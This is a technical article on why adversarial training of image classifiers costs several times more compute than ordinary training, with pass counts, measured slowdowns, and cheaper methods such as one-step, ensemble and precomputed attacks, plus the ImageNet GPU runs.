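# The computational cost of adversarial training and methods to reduce it

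## Why adversarial training costs several times more than ordinary training

Adversarial training makes a neural network more resistant to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets them wrong. During training, an attack algorithm slightly alters each example to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered version. Two research groups, one including Battista Biggio and the other Christian Szegedy, described adversarial examples in 2013, and researchers have since studied them mainly in image classification.

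Many defences followed, and most failed once somebody designed an attack specifically against them. Adversarial training has held up far better, but it takes much longer than ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one, depending on how many steps the attack uses.

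### The attack inside the training loop

In this section, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training lowers. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change added to the input, and the radius $\varepsilon$ is its maximum size. For images, this limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

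Adversarial training then has this objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on an example. The outer minimization chooses weights that make this loss small on average. No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so in practice an attack approximates it, and running that attack accounts for most of the extra computation.

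The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves each pixel value by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss. This single long step would give the exact worst case if the loss were linear in the input, but it can overshoot because the loss is nonlinear.

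Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard attack for training in 2017, takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, commonly 2/255 for a radius of 8/255, and clipping limits each pixel change to the radius. PGD-K means PGD with K steps.

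Setting K to 1 would save most of the computation, but networks trained this way with plain FGSM fail against multi-step attacks. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used plain FGSM to train CIFAR-10 networks, which on average classified about 70% of test images correctly under an FGSM attack but 0.01% under PGD-10. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting, and fear of it led them to keep using seven or ten steps per update on CIFAR-10, and 40 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

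### Counting the passes in one update

Two operations make up nearly all the computation. A forward pass runs a batch of inputs through the network to get the loss. A backward pass runs from the loss back through the network to get gradients. An ordinary training update takes one of each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, write out multi-step adversarial training as a short algorithm, and for PGD-7 one update goes as follows:

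1. Take a batch of images and start with a perturbation of zero, or a random one inside the radius.
2. Run the perturbed images forward to get the loss.
3. Run backward to the pixels to get the gradient with respect to the perturbation.
4. Move each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Run the final perturbed images forward once more, run backward to the weights, and update the weights.

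Training with seven PGD steps takes eight forward passes and eight backward passes for each weight update, while ordinary training takes one of each. Shafahi and colleagues give the general rule that training with PGD-K takes roughly K+1 times the computation of ordinary training. Wong and colleagues say "N times slower" for N steps, which follows the same reasoning but leaves out the final update.

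The K+1 rule assumes that a backward pass to the pixels takes as much computation as a backward pass to the weights. The pass to the pixels takes less because it can skip the weight gradients. A typical layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix of weights, $z = Wa$. During backpropagation, the layer receives $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, and the computer can form two products from it. The first, $W^\top g$, is the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the layer below needs to continue the chain. The second, $g a^\top$, is the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, which the optimiser uses to update them. Each product takes about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication.

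A full backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and a full training pass takes as much as three. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, gives the same 2:1 ratio of backward to forward computation in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. This ratio is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI finds that it is close to 2:1 for deep convolutional networks with large batches, and anywhere from 1:1 to 3:1 in other settings.

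An attack step leaves the weights alone. It needs the chain of $W^\top g$ products all the way down to the pixels and has no use for any $g a^\top$, so its backward pass costs one unit instead of two. With a forward pass as the unit, an attack step costs 2, the final update costs 3, and the slowdown is

$$\frac{2K+3}{3} = 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}K$$

Each attack step adds two thirds of the computation of an ordinary update, whereas the K+1 rule counts each step as a full update. The fraction is the same for language models. The usual estimate for training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text is 6ND operations, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) estimates that a forward pass plus a backward pass to the input takes about 4ND.

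### What the clock shows

Shafahi and colleagues report training times for a wide residual network, a common image classifier. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and PGD-7 training took 5,418, a factor of 6.9. The K+1 rule gives 8 and the finer count gives 5.7. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ordinary training took 811 minutes and PGD-2 training took 2,053, a factor of 2.5. Here the K+1 rule gives 3 and the finer count gives 2.3. The CIFAR-10 factor is less certain because it is based on a model that Madry's group had trained. Wong and colleagues report 4,966 minutes for what looks like the same model, which would lower the factor to 6.4.

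*Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, gives a second set of timings, measured on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 24 minutes, one-step adversarial training took 40 and PGD training took 199. The survey doesn't give the number of PGD steps beside the time, but it lists the same method elsewhere as PGD-10.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) covers the widest range of K, with times for PGD training of a small MNIST network using 1 to 40 steps. The times fit a straight line, 5.4 + 2.65K seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data), where the 5.4 seconds represent an ordinary epoch.

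| Training run | Measured slowdown | K+1 | (2K+3)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one step (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-2 (Shafahi and colleagues) | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-7 (Shafahi and colleagues) | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-7 (Shafahi and colleagues) | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, probably PGD-10 (Zhao and colleagues) | 8.3 | 11 | 7.7 |
| MNIST, PGD-40 (Johnson and Rim) | 20.5 | 41 | 27.7 |

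On the CIFAR datasets, the actual figure lies between the two estimates, mostly closer to the finer one. Some of the excess over the finer estimate may arise because code that calls a framework's standard backward routine can compute the weight gradients at every attack step and then discard them, which pushes the figure towards K+1.

The MNIST runs took about half an ordinary epoch per attack step, less than either estimate. This is probably because each batch held only 30 images while one layer had more than six million weights. The optimiser updates every weight once per batch, whatever the batch size, and attack steps skip that work. At the 3:1 end of Epoch AI's range, a training pass takes 4 units and an attack step still takes 2, which is exactly half. The finer count is therefore the better guide for ordinary network and batch sizes, and the K+1 rule is closer to an upper limit.

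### How the TRADES loss reaches a factor of nine

Many of the strongest CIFAR-10 models come from a variant called TRADES. Its loss has one term for accuracy on the clean image and another for the distance between the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image, so every update needs both versions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state that an update with TRADES and a 10-step attack costs nine times an ordinary one. They measured it with the operation counter in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, and then itemised the result in forward-pass units:

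- The ten attack steps cost 2 each, which makes 20.
- The attack works by pushing the perturbed output away from the clean output, so it needs one forward pass on the clean images: 1.
- The loss takes a forward pass on the clean images and another on the perturbed ones: 2.
- The backward pass to the weights covers both sets of images, so it costs twice the usual 2: 4.

A TRADES update totals 27 units, against 3 for an ordinary update, a factor of 9. Plain PGD-10 takes 23 units, and TRADES adds 4 because it also processes the clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their code runs the clean images forward twice and could reuse the first result, which would reduce the total to 26 and the factor to 8.7. Teymourian and colleagues seem to assume this reuse, since they count 12 forward passes for TRADES where the itemised list has 13. Zhao and colleagues measured 241 minutes for TRADES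 against 24 for ordinary training, a factor of 10. This is slightly higher than the count predicts, as was their PGD time.

### One formula for the whole bill

All these cases fit one expression for the cost of a training run:

$$\text{cost} = E \times n \times (p \times K \times c_{\text{step}} + c_{\text{update}})$$

$E$ is the number of epochs, $n$ the number of examples, $p$ the fraction of examples attacked, and $K$ the number of attack steps. $c_{\text{step}}$ and $c_{\text{update}}$ are the compute needed for one attack step and one weight update. In standard PGD training, $p$ is 1, $c_{\text{step}}$ is 2 and $c_{\text{update}}$ is 3. In TRADES as Bartoldson and colleagues run it, $c_{\text{update}}$ rises to 7 if it includes the extra clean pass.

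On the schedule of Zhao and colleagues, which runs 110 epochs over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, ordinary training takes 16.5 million forward-pass units, one-step adversarial training takes 27.5 million and PGD-10 training takes 126.5 million. Going from ten attack steps to one therefore reduces computation by a factor of 4.6 (the measured times, 199 and 40 minutes, give 5.0). The reduction is less than tenfold because the model's weights still have to be updated. Even if the attack required no computation, training would still take as much as ordinary training, and reducing it further would require fewer epochs, fewer examples or a smaller network.

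The main ways of cutting the cost sort themselves by the term they act on:

| Term | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Attack steps, $K$ | One-step attacks, with or without a random start; starting each attack from a perturbation saved in an earlier epoch; using fewer steps in part of the training |
| Cost per step, $c_{\text{step}}$ | Computing the attacks in advance on other models; confining most attack steps to the first layers; "free" training, which takes the attack's gradient from the same backward pass as the weight update |
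| Fraction attacked, $p$ | Attacking only some of the images |
| Examples, $n$ | Training on a coreset, a small weighted subset chosen to stand in for the full data |
| Epochs, $E$ | Faster learning-rate schedules; a short period of adversarial training on a network that has already had ordinary training |

Research on scaling laws treats the total computation as fixed and looks for the best way to divide it between network size and data. Other methods replace the attack with a loss penalty for being too sensitive to small changes in each training example. This replaces $p \times K \times c_{\text{step}}$ with the computation needed for the penalty, which is rarely zero. With Johnson and Rim's penalty, an MNIST epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 5.4 for ordinary training and 110.5 for PGD-40.

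### Operations, minutes and memory

The formula counts FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a computation takes. This count is the same on any machine, which makes it the fairest measure for comparing methods across papers, but it doesn't determine running time. Epoch AI measured the fraction of a graphics processor's rated speed that real training uses and got between 0.3 and 0.75 for most network designs, so the running times of two runs with equal FLOPs can differ by a factor of 2.5.

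Attack steps are also hard to speed up with more hardware because, as Johnson and Rim point out, each step depends on the perturbation from the previous step. Extra processors can split a batch of images between them, but they can't run the K steps in parallel.

Training times from different papers are nearly useless for comparing methods. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7 in 68.8 minutes, and the same table lists 4,966 minutes for the original PGD-7 model. Both runs used a seven-step attack. The 72-fold gap arose because the faster run used far fewer epochs, half-precision arithmetic (which performs the same number of FLOPs in less time) and a different network. A slowdown factor is meaningful only when the ordinary and adversarial runs share a machine and a training recipe, as in the survey timings above.

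During a forward pass, the computer stores each layer's output in memory for the backward pass. PGD can discard those values after every step, so PGD-10 needs about as much memory as ordinary training even though it takes eleven times as many passes. Teymourian and colleagues estimate that TRADES needs roughly three times as much. They also tried ATAS, a one-step method that keeps information on every training image between epochs, but their RTX 4090 did not have enough memory to run it on the TinyImageNet dataset.

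Pass counts can also be a poor guide to training time. ELLE, a one-step method with an added penalty, takes three forward and two backward passes per batch, only one forward pass more than SORA, the method Teymourian and colleagues propose. In their tests, ELLE took twice as long as SORA and used three times as much memory. Their count doesn't include batch size, and ELLE works on enlarged batches.

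### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

A method that reduces computation is useful only if the trained network remains robust. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack. The attack must be specified because a weak one makes the network look more robust than it is. The 70% and 0.01% reported above for plain FGSM training come from the same networks.

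The usual remedy is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, put together from four attacks. The settings are fixed, so nobody can tune the test, by accident or otherwise, to suit a defence. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the line-up in current use:

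- Auto-PGD, a form of PGD without a step size to tune, on the standard cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD again, on a different loss and aimed at particular wrong classes.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square Attack, which changes the image by random search and uses no gradients.

Square Attack is included because some defences make gradient-based attacks fail by making gradients uninformative, without making the network any more robust.

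Networks score lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, but the size of the gap varies. Bartoldson and colleagues put it at about one percentage point when PGD uses 40 steps and a stronger loss. They use that version of PGD for much of their work because it needs far less compute than AutoAttack. The gap is wider when PGD uses only ten steps. The CIFAR-10 networks that Teymourian and colleagues trained with PGD-10 scored 50.6% under PGD-10 and 46.2% under AutoAttack.

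The gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack scores varies between training methods, so the two attacks can rank methods differently. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with AAER, another one-step method with a penalty. It scored 23.8% under PGD-10 and 1.9% under AutoAttack, while the network trained with PGD-10 fell only from 54.5% to 50.7%.

The ranking of two methods can even reverse depending on the attack used to test them. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, FGSM-PCO, a one-step method that trained in 60 minutes, beat PGD training by 55.7% to 52.2% under PGD-50 but trailed it by 48.0% to 48.8% under AutoAttack. That is still a very good result for less than a third of the training time, but reporting only PGD-50 would have made FGSM-PCO seem more robust than PGD training rather than nearly as robust.

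The radius also has to match. Johnson and Rim ran AutoAttack on their penalty-trained MNIST network and on one trained with PGD-40, setting the radius as a fraction of the image's overall size. At a radius of 0.01, the penalty-trained network scored 99.3% and the PGD-40 network 99.2%, a difference of a few test images. At 0.15, they scored 60.3% and 76.0%, respectively.

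## One-step attacks and attacks precomputed from other models (2016 to 2017)

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so an eightfold increase in training computation is much less practical there than on CIFAR-10. The first adversarial training at this scale therefore used a single attack step. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on 50 machines, with 32 images per machine in each batch. They replaced 16 of the 32 with attacked versions.

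Under the K+1 rule, attacking every image with one step doubles the training computation. Attacking half of them multiplies it by 1.5, or by 1.33 under the finer count, since the average image then takes 4 forward-pass units instead of 3. Kurakin and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images mainly to protect clean accuracy, which fell from 77.6% to 76.3% when they attacked all 32 images. They also drew a new radius for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed radius were robust only at that radius.

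The results looked excellent against one-step attacks. At a radius of 16/255, accuracy under these attacks rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Attacking only 4 of every 32 training images, which adds about 8% to the computation, still raised accuracy to 65.8%.

### Label leaking

These figures come from an attack other than plain FGSM. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with plain FGSM, the network correctly classified 88.7% of images attacked at a radius of 8/255 but only 76.6% of clean images, even though an attack should never make images easier to classify.

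They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single step turns that gradient into a simple, predictable pattern from which the network can learn to read the label. To prevent this, they instead stepped towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which doesn't require the correct label. With this attack, accuracy at 8/255 was 73.4%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%, as expected. Leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their output is more varied.

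### Failure against iterative attacks

Removing the leak did not make the network robust to stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues ran an iterative version of the least-likely-class attack, with 20 small steps at a radius of 16/255. The adversarially trained network scored 1.5% and an ordinary one 0.7%. At 2/255 the scores were 29.1% and 23.3%. They also trained on iterative attacks, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit.

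An attacker who can't see a network's weights may attack a different network and hope that the result *transfers*, meaning that it also fools the target. This is a black-box attack, whereas a white-box attacker has the weights. Among FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start, compared with 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step training gave some indirect protection against black-box attackers, since the attacks it failed to stop rarely transferred.

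*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was too optimistic. The same network was 73.4% accurate under a white-box one-step attack, but only 63.7% accurate under a one-step attack computed on a different model, Inception v4. Full access to the weights should make an attack stronger, so the network's own gradients had to be misleading.

They explain that one-step training has two solutions. The network can become robust, or it can bend its loss surface close to each training image so that the gradient there no longer points towards the damaging perturbations. Both make the training loss small. To see which had happened, they compared the loss caused by a one-step attack with that caused by an iterative attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and only 7% on the adversarially trained one. Adding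 a small random step before the gradient step escaped the bent region and cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%.

Training on this randomised attack didn't solve the problem either. A small MNIST network trained that way scored above 90% on the randomised attack but only 18.0% under PGD-20. One-step training that resists PGD came in 2020.

### Attacks from fixed source models

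The bent surface can form only because the network being trained also determines the attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke this link by taking some of the attacks from other networks, in a method they called ensemble adversarial training:

1. Take two or three networks that have already had ordinary training, and freeze their weights. These are the source models.
2. For each batch, pick one source at random, either a frozen model or the network in training.
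3. Compute a one-step perturbation on that source for half the images in the batch.
4. Replace those images with their attacked versions and keep the rest clean.
5. Update the weights of the network in training, and leave the source models as they are.

Changing the network's weights in step 5 can't weaken an attack that comes from a frozen model, so the network has to classify the perturbed image correctly. Random rotation also gives an image different perturbations in different epochs, although Tramèr and colleagues found that this variety mattered less than separating the attack from the network being trained.

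### The cost of computing attacks in advance

A frozen source model gives the same gradient for the same image in every epoch, so the attack can be computed once, before training starts, and then read from disk. This takes one attack step per image for each source model, or two thirds of the computation of an ordinary epoch if the source is as large as the network being trained.

Storage is manageable for one-step attacks. Inception v3 usually takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. A one-step perturbation adds or subtracts the radius at each value, so it can be stored as one sign bit per value, and the same signs work for any radius. This comes to about 43 gigabytes per source model for all of ImageNet. Multi-step perturbations can take any value within the radius, and would need about 343 gigabytes at one byte per value.

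With two frozen source models and stored attacks, only one batch in three needs attack passes during training. This reduces the average computation per image from 4 units, in Kurakin and colleagues' training, to 3.33. But Tramèr and colleagues needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for Kurakin and colleagues' network, so even with stored attacks the whole run would have taken about 25% more computation.

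They kept all the models in memory instead of storing the attacks, and had to halve the batch to 16 images per machine to make room. They attribute the slower training partly to the smaller batch and partly to the harder examples. Storing the attacks might have avoided some of the extra epochs. In 2017, the method improved protection against transferred attacks but did not reduce the total computation.

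### ImageNet results under transferred attacks

Tramèr and colleagues tested each network against 20 attacks with a radius of 16/256, computed on models not used in its training, and reported the most damaging attack.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 78.0% | 59.2% |
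| Inception v3, ensemble with two frozen sources | 76.4% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three frozen sources | 75.8% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 80.2% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two frozen sources | 79.8% | 73.0% |

Both designs gain about seven points over one-step training. The larger network, Inception ResNet v2, also came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a competition on defences at NIPS 2017. Attackers in that competition had no access to the weights.

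These scores depended on which models the attacks came from. Tramèr and colleagues had computed attacks only on models with ordinary or one-step training. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) computed them on a network trained with multi-step adversarial training, and these attacks reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%.

### ImageNet results under white-box attacks

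Training with frozen sources protects much less well against white-box attacks, where the attacker has direct access to the weights. Under a one-step attack of this kind, Inception v3 reached 70.0% accuracy with two frozen sources and 56.7% with three, compared with 73.4% for one-step training alone. The drop makes sense because a larger share of frozen sources means that fewer of the training attacks are computed on the network itself.

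Ensemble training gave no robustness to iterative white-box attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues found error rates similar to those of the earlier one-step network. Kannan and colleagues later measured the accuracy of an ensemble-trained network at 1.3% under the strongest white-box attack they tried, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Their attacks had to make the network predict a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

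### Why a stored attack stops being the worst case

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss rises by roughly $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the current network's loss with respect to the input. A fresh one-step attack matches every sign in $g$ and raises the loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A stored attack has a fixed pattern of signs $s_i$ and raises it by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

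When the stored signs match the network's gradient, this sum is close to the maximum. Training then lowers it, most easily by changing the gradient so that the positive and negative terms cancel, and the individual $|g_i|$ can stay as large as before. The stored perturbation becomes harmless, but an attacker who recomputes the signs still gets the full increase in loss. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a few stored patterns rule out very few of the directions in which the loss can rise.

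Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) measured this loss of strength on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255 in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. Iterative attacks computed on one ordinary network reduced another ordinary network's accuracy to 2.7%. Under the same attacks, a network with one-step adversarial training had 55.8% accuracy, but this fell to 28.5% when the attacks were computed on a second network with one-step adversarial training. Attacks transfer best between networks trained in the same way, and adversarial training makes a network less like the ordinary networks used to compute the attacks.

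Na and colleagues therefore took their stored iterative attacks from a network that had already been through adversarial training, and added fresh one-step attacks on the network in training. This had limited success. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports 16% accuracy for this defence at a radius of 0.015 (about 4/255), against more than 70% for training on fresh multi-step attacks. Several later methods keep stored attacks current in another way, by saving perturbations from the network's own earlier epochs and continuing to update them.

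### Stored attacks as a defence against transfer only

A more recent version of precomputation defends only against transferred attacks, not white-box ones. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume that the defender keeps the weights secret and that attackers work from publicly available models. They select three or four varied public models, compute PGD-10 attacks on them in advance, and train on the stored results.

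Their time estimate uses T for one epoch of ordinary PGD adversarial training. Computing the attacks takes 16T, for four source models and four randomly started versions of each image. Each training epoch then takes 0.2T, so 50 epochs take 26T including the attack computation, instead of 50T. Longer training saves more time because the attacks are computed only once. The 200 epochs that they used on CIFAR-10 would take 56T instead of 200T. Storing one version per image instead of four would reduce this to 44T, and it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a percentage point.

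On ImageNet, the PubDef network scored 63.0% under the strongest of 264 transferred attacks, compared with 36.2% for the best public adversarially trained model of the same design. PubDef's clean accuracy was 78.6%, less than two points below that of an undefended network. The 0.2T figure applies to training with one randomly chosen stored attack per update, which scored 58.6%. The 63.0% result came from a loss that uses all the stored attacks in each update and so takes more computation.

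White-box PGD with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Keeping the weights secret gives little protection if attackers can query the network freely. Under Square Attack with 1,000 queries per image, PubDef's CIFAR-10 network scored 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the best adversarially trained model. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend a separate defence against query-based attacks. When they added random noise to the inputs for this purpose, PubDef's accuracy rose to 79.8%, compared with 78.9% for the adversarially trained model with the same noise.

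### A precomputed generator of perturbations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, store a generator instead of perturbations. Their Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA) is a small network that takes an image and returns a perturbation in one forward pass, limited to a radius of 0.03, or just under 8/255. "Universal" means that one generator is meant to work with any classifier, though each image still gets its own perturbation.

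The generator trains for ten epochs to raise a classifier's loss. The classifier gets new random weights at the start of each epoch and keeps them until the next. This prevents the generator from specialising in one set of weights, but the classifiers it attacks are untrained. The generator is then frozen and used to perturb the training images as they are prepared. One forward pass through the generator replaces the attack's forward and backward passes, and there is no need to store a large set of perturbations.

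Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used FGSM with and without a random start, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which searches for a damaging perturbation by optimisation) and the Pixel attack, which changes individual pixels without using gradients. They did not use AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 comparison with PGD training ran on one RTX 4090:

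| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 78.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% | 10 h 43 min |
| UAA with random erasing and AugMix | 92.3% | 54.6% | 48.8% | 6 h 59 min |
| UAA with RandAugment | 91.4% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 2 h 2 min |

Much of the robustness measured here comes from random erasing, AugMix and RandAugment, which are ordinary ways of varying training images. UAA scored 25.1% under PGD without them, while random erasing and AugMix together scored 33.6% without UAA.

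The method therefore still trails PGD training by 19 points under a white-box PGD attack, while saving about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that PGD training has an advantage in this test because it trains on the same attack. That is partly fair, but FGSM is the weaker attack, so a lead under FGSM doesn't make up for the deficit under PGD.

The PGD scores may also be too high. A properly run multi-step attack should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM at the same radius, yet the PGD-trained network scored 19 points higher under PGD than under FGSM. On CIFAR-100, UAA scored 30.5% under PGD and 19.5% under FGSM. Either the PGD attack was weak or the two attacks used different settings. The softened training labels, which train the network to be less than fully confident in the correct class, are another reason for doubt. With RandAugment and no adversarial examples, softening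 the labels raised FGSM accuracy from 6.4% to 43.5%. Such a large increase may mean that the gradients became less useful to an attacker, which a test with AutoAttack could have revealed.

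## Multi-step training on ImageNet with GPU clusters (2018 to 2019)

By early 2018, multi-step adversarial training worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the one-step and ensemble-trained ImageNet networks still misclassified about 99% of images under strong iterative white-box attacks. Over the next two years, three groups ran multi-step training on ImageNet by spreading the work over 53 to 128 GPUs. This shortened the runs to between about 1.5 and 6 days but did not reduce the total computation.

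### The first run, on 53 GPUs

Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 53 workers, each with one Nvidia P100 graphics card. Another 17 parameter servers, running on ordinary processors, stored the weights and updated them. One update went roughly as follows:

1. Each worker fetches the current weights and takes 32 images.
2. It runs the whole attack on its own images, without contacting the other workers.
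3. It computes the weight gradients and sends them to the servers.
4. The servers average the gradients from 50 workers and update the weights once.
5. All workers start the next batch from the new weights.

The effective batch size was therefore 1,600 images. The other three workers were backups, so a slow machine would not hold up the rest. Training took about six days.

This arrangement, called synchronous data parallelism, suits adversarial training well because the workers exchange gradients only once per update, however many steps the attack takes. Kannan and colleagues also tried asynchronous updates, where the servers apply each worker's gradients as soon as they arrive. Training converged poorly because the gradients were stale, meaning that the weights had changed since the worker fetched them. In adversarial training the attack is also stale, since the worker computes it on the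 same old weights.

The network scored 3.9% under the strongest white-box attack tested. Adversarial logit pairing, which adds a penalty when the network's raw class scores differ between a clean image and its attacked version, raised this to 27.9%. The gain disappeared under longer attacks. Xie and Yuille (2019) retrained a network with the same settings in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, and it scored 38.1% under 10 steps of PGD and 2.1% under 2,000 steps.

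### Thirty attack steps on 128 GPUs

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained the first ImageNet networks that kept much of their accuracy under long multi-step attacks. They trained ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, image classifiers with 101 and 152 layers, on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 images on each, for a batch of 4,096. The attack used in training took 30 steps of size 1 within a radius of 16, on a 256-level brightness scale. Training lasted 110 epochs, which took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152.

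ResNet-152 had 52.5% accuracy under PGD-10. Adding four blocks that smooth the network's internal feature maps raised this to 55.7%. With these blocks, accuracy under PGD-2000 was 42.6%.

Xie and colleagues estimate that training with 30 attack steps takes about 30 times as much computation as standard training. The more detailed count in the first section gives a factor of 21, with 63 forward-pass units per image for adversarial training and 3 for standard training.

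Even with 128 GPUs, the attack took up nearly all of the training time. Each attack step starts from the result of the previous one, so an update requires 31 forward and backward passes in sequence, however many GPUs share the batch. ImageNet gives about 313 batches of 4,096 per epoch, or 34,000 updates over 110 epochs, so a 38-hour run averages about four seconds per update.

### A separate radius for every image

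Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, used almost the same set-up but gave each training image its own radius. They aimed to recover clean accuracy, reasoning that a large radius is too demanding for images that already resemble another class.

After 30 epochs at a fixed radius of 16/255, Balaji and colleagues' method attacks each image with PGD-10 at a radius slightly above its previous one. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the radius grows. If not, the method runs PGD-10 again at the old radius, which it keeps if the network classifies the image correctly and shrinks otherwise. It then runs the usual 30-step attack. The search uses ten-step attacks to save time, but still adds 10 to 20 attack steps per image.

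With the extra computation, ResNet-152's clean accuracy rose from 57.3% to 67.4%. Under PGD-1000, its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 66.0% at a radius of 4/255 but fell from 40.4% to 27.9% at the full radius of 16/255. The gains may well be worth the loss at 16/255.

### The runs in GPU-hours

Multiplying the number of GPUs by the running time gives GPU-hours, a rough measure of the compute each run used. The table also includes a much smaller run from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018).

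| Run | Network | Attack steps | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Inception v3 | 10 | 53 P100 | about 6 days | about 7,600 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 30 | 128 V100 | 38 h | 4,864 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 30 | 128 V100 | 52 h | 6,656 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 30, plus radius search | 64 V100 | 92 h | 5,888 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 30, plus radius search | 128 | 78 h | 9,984 |
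| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 30, plus radius search | 128 | 94 h | 12,032 |
| Wang and Zhang | ResNet-50 | 2 | 8 | about 2 days | about 384 |

These totals are poor measures of each method's efficiency because they also depend on hardware and software. Kannan and colleagues used more GPU-hours than Xie and colleagues for a third as many attack steps, partly because the P100 is an older and slower card. The ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 runs of Balaji and colleagues took about twice as long as those of Xie and colleagues on the same number of GPUs. The radius search explains only part of this difference, since by the finer count it adds between a quarter and a half to a run's computation. The two groups used different frameworks, PyTorch and Tensorpack, which may account for some of the rest.

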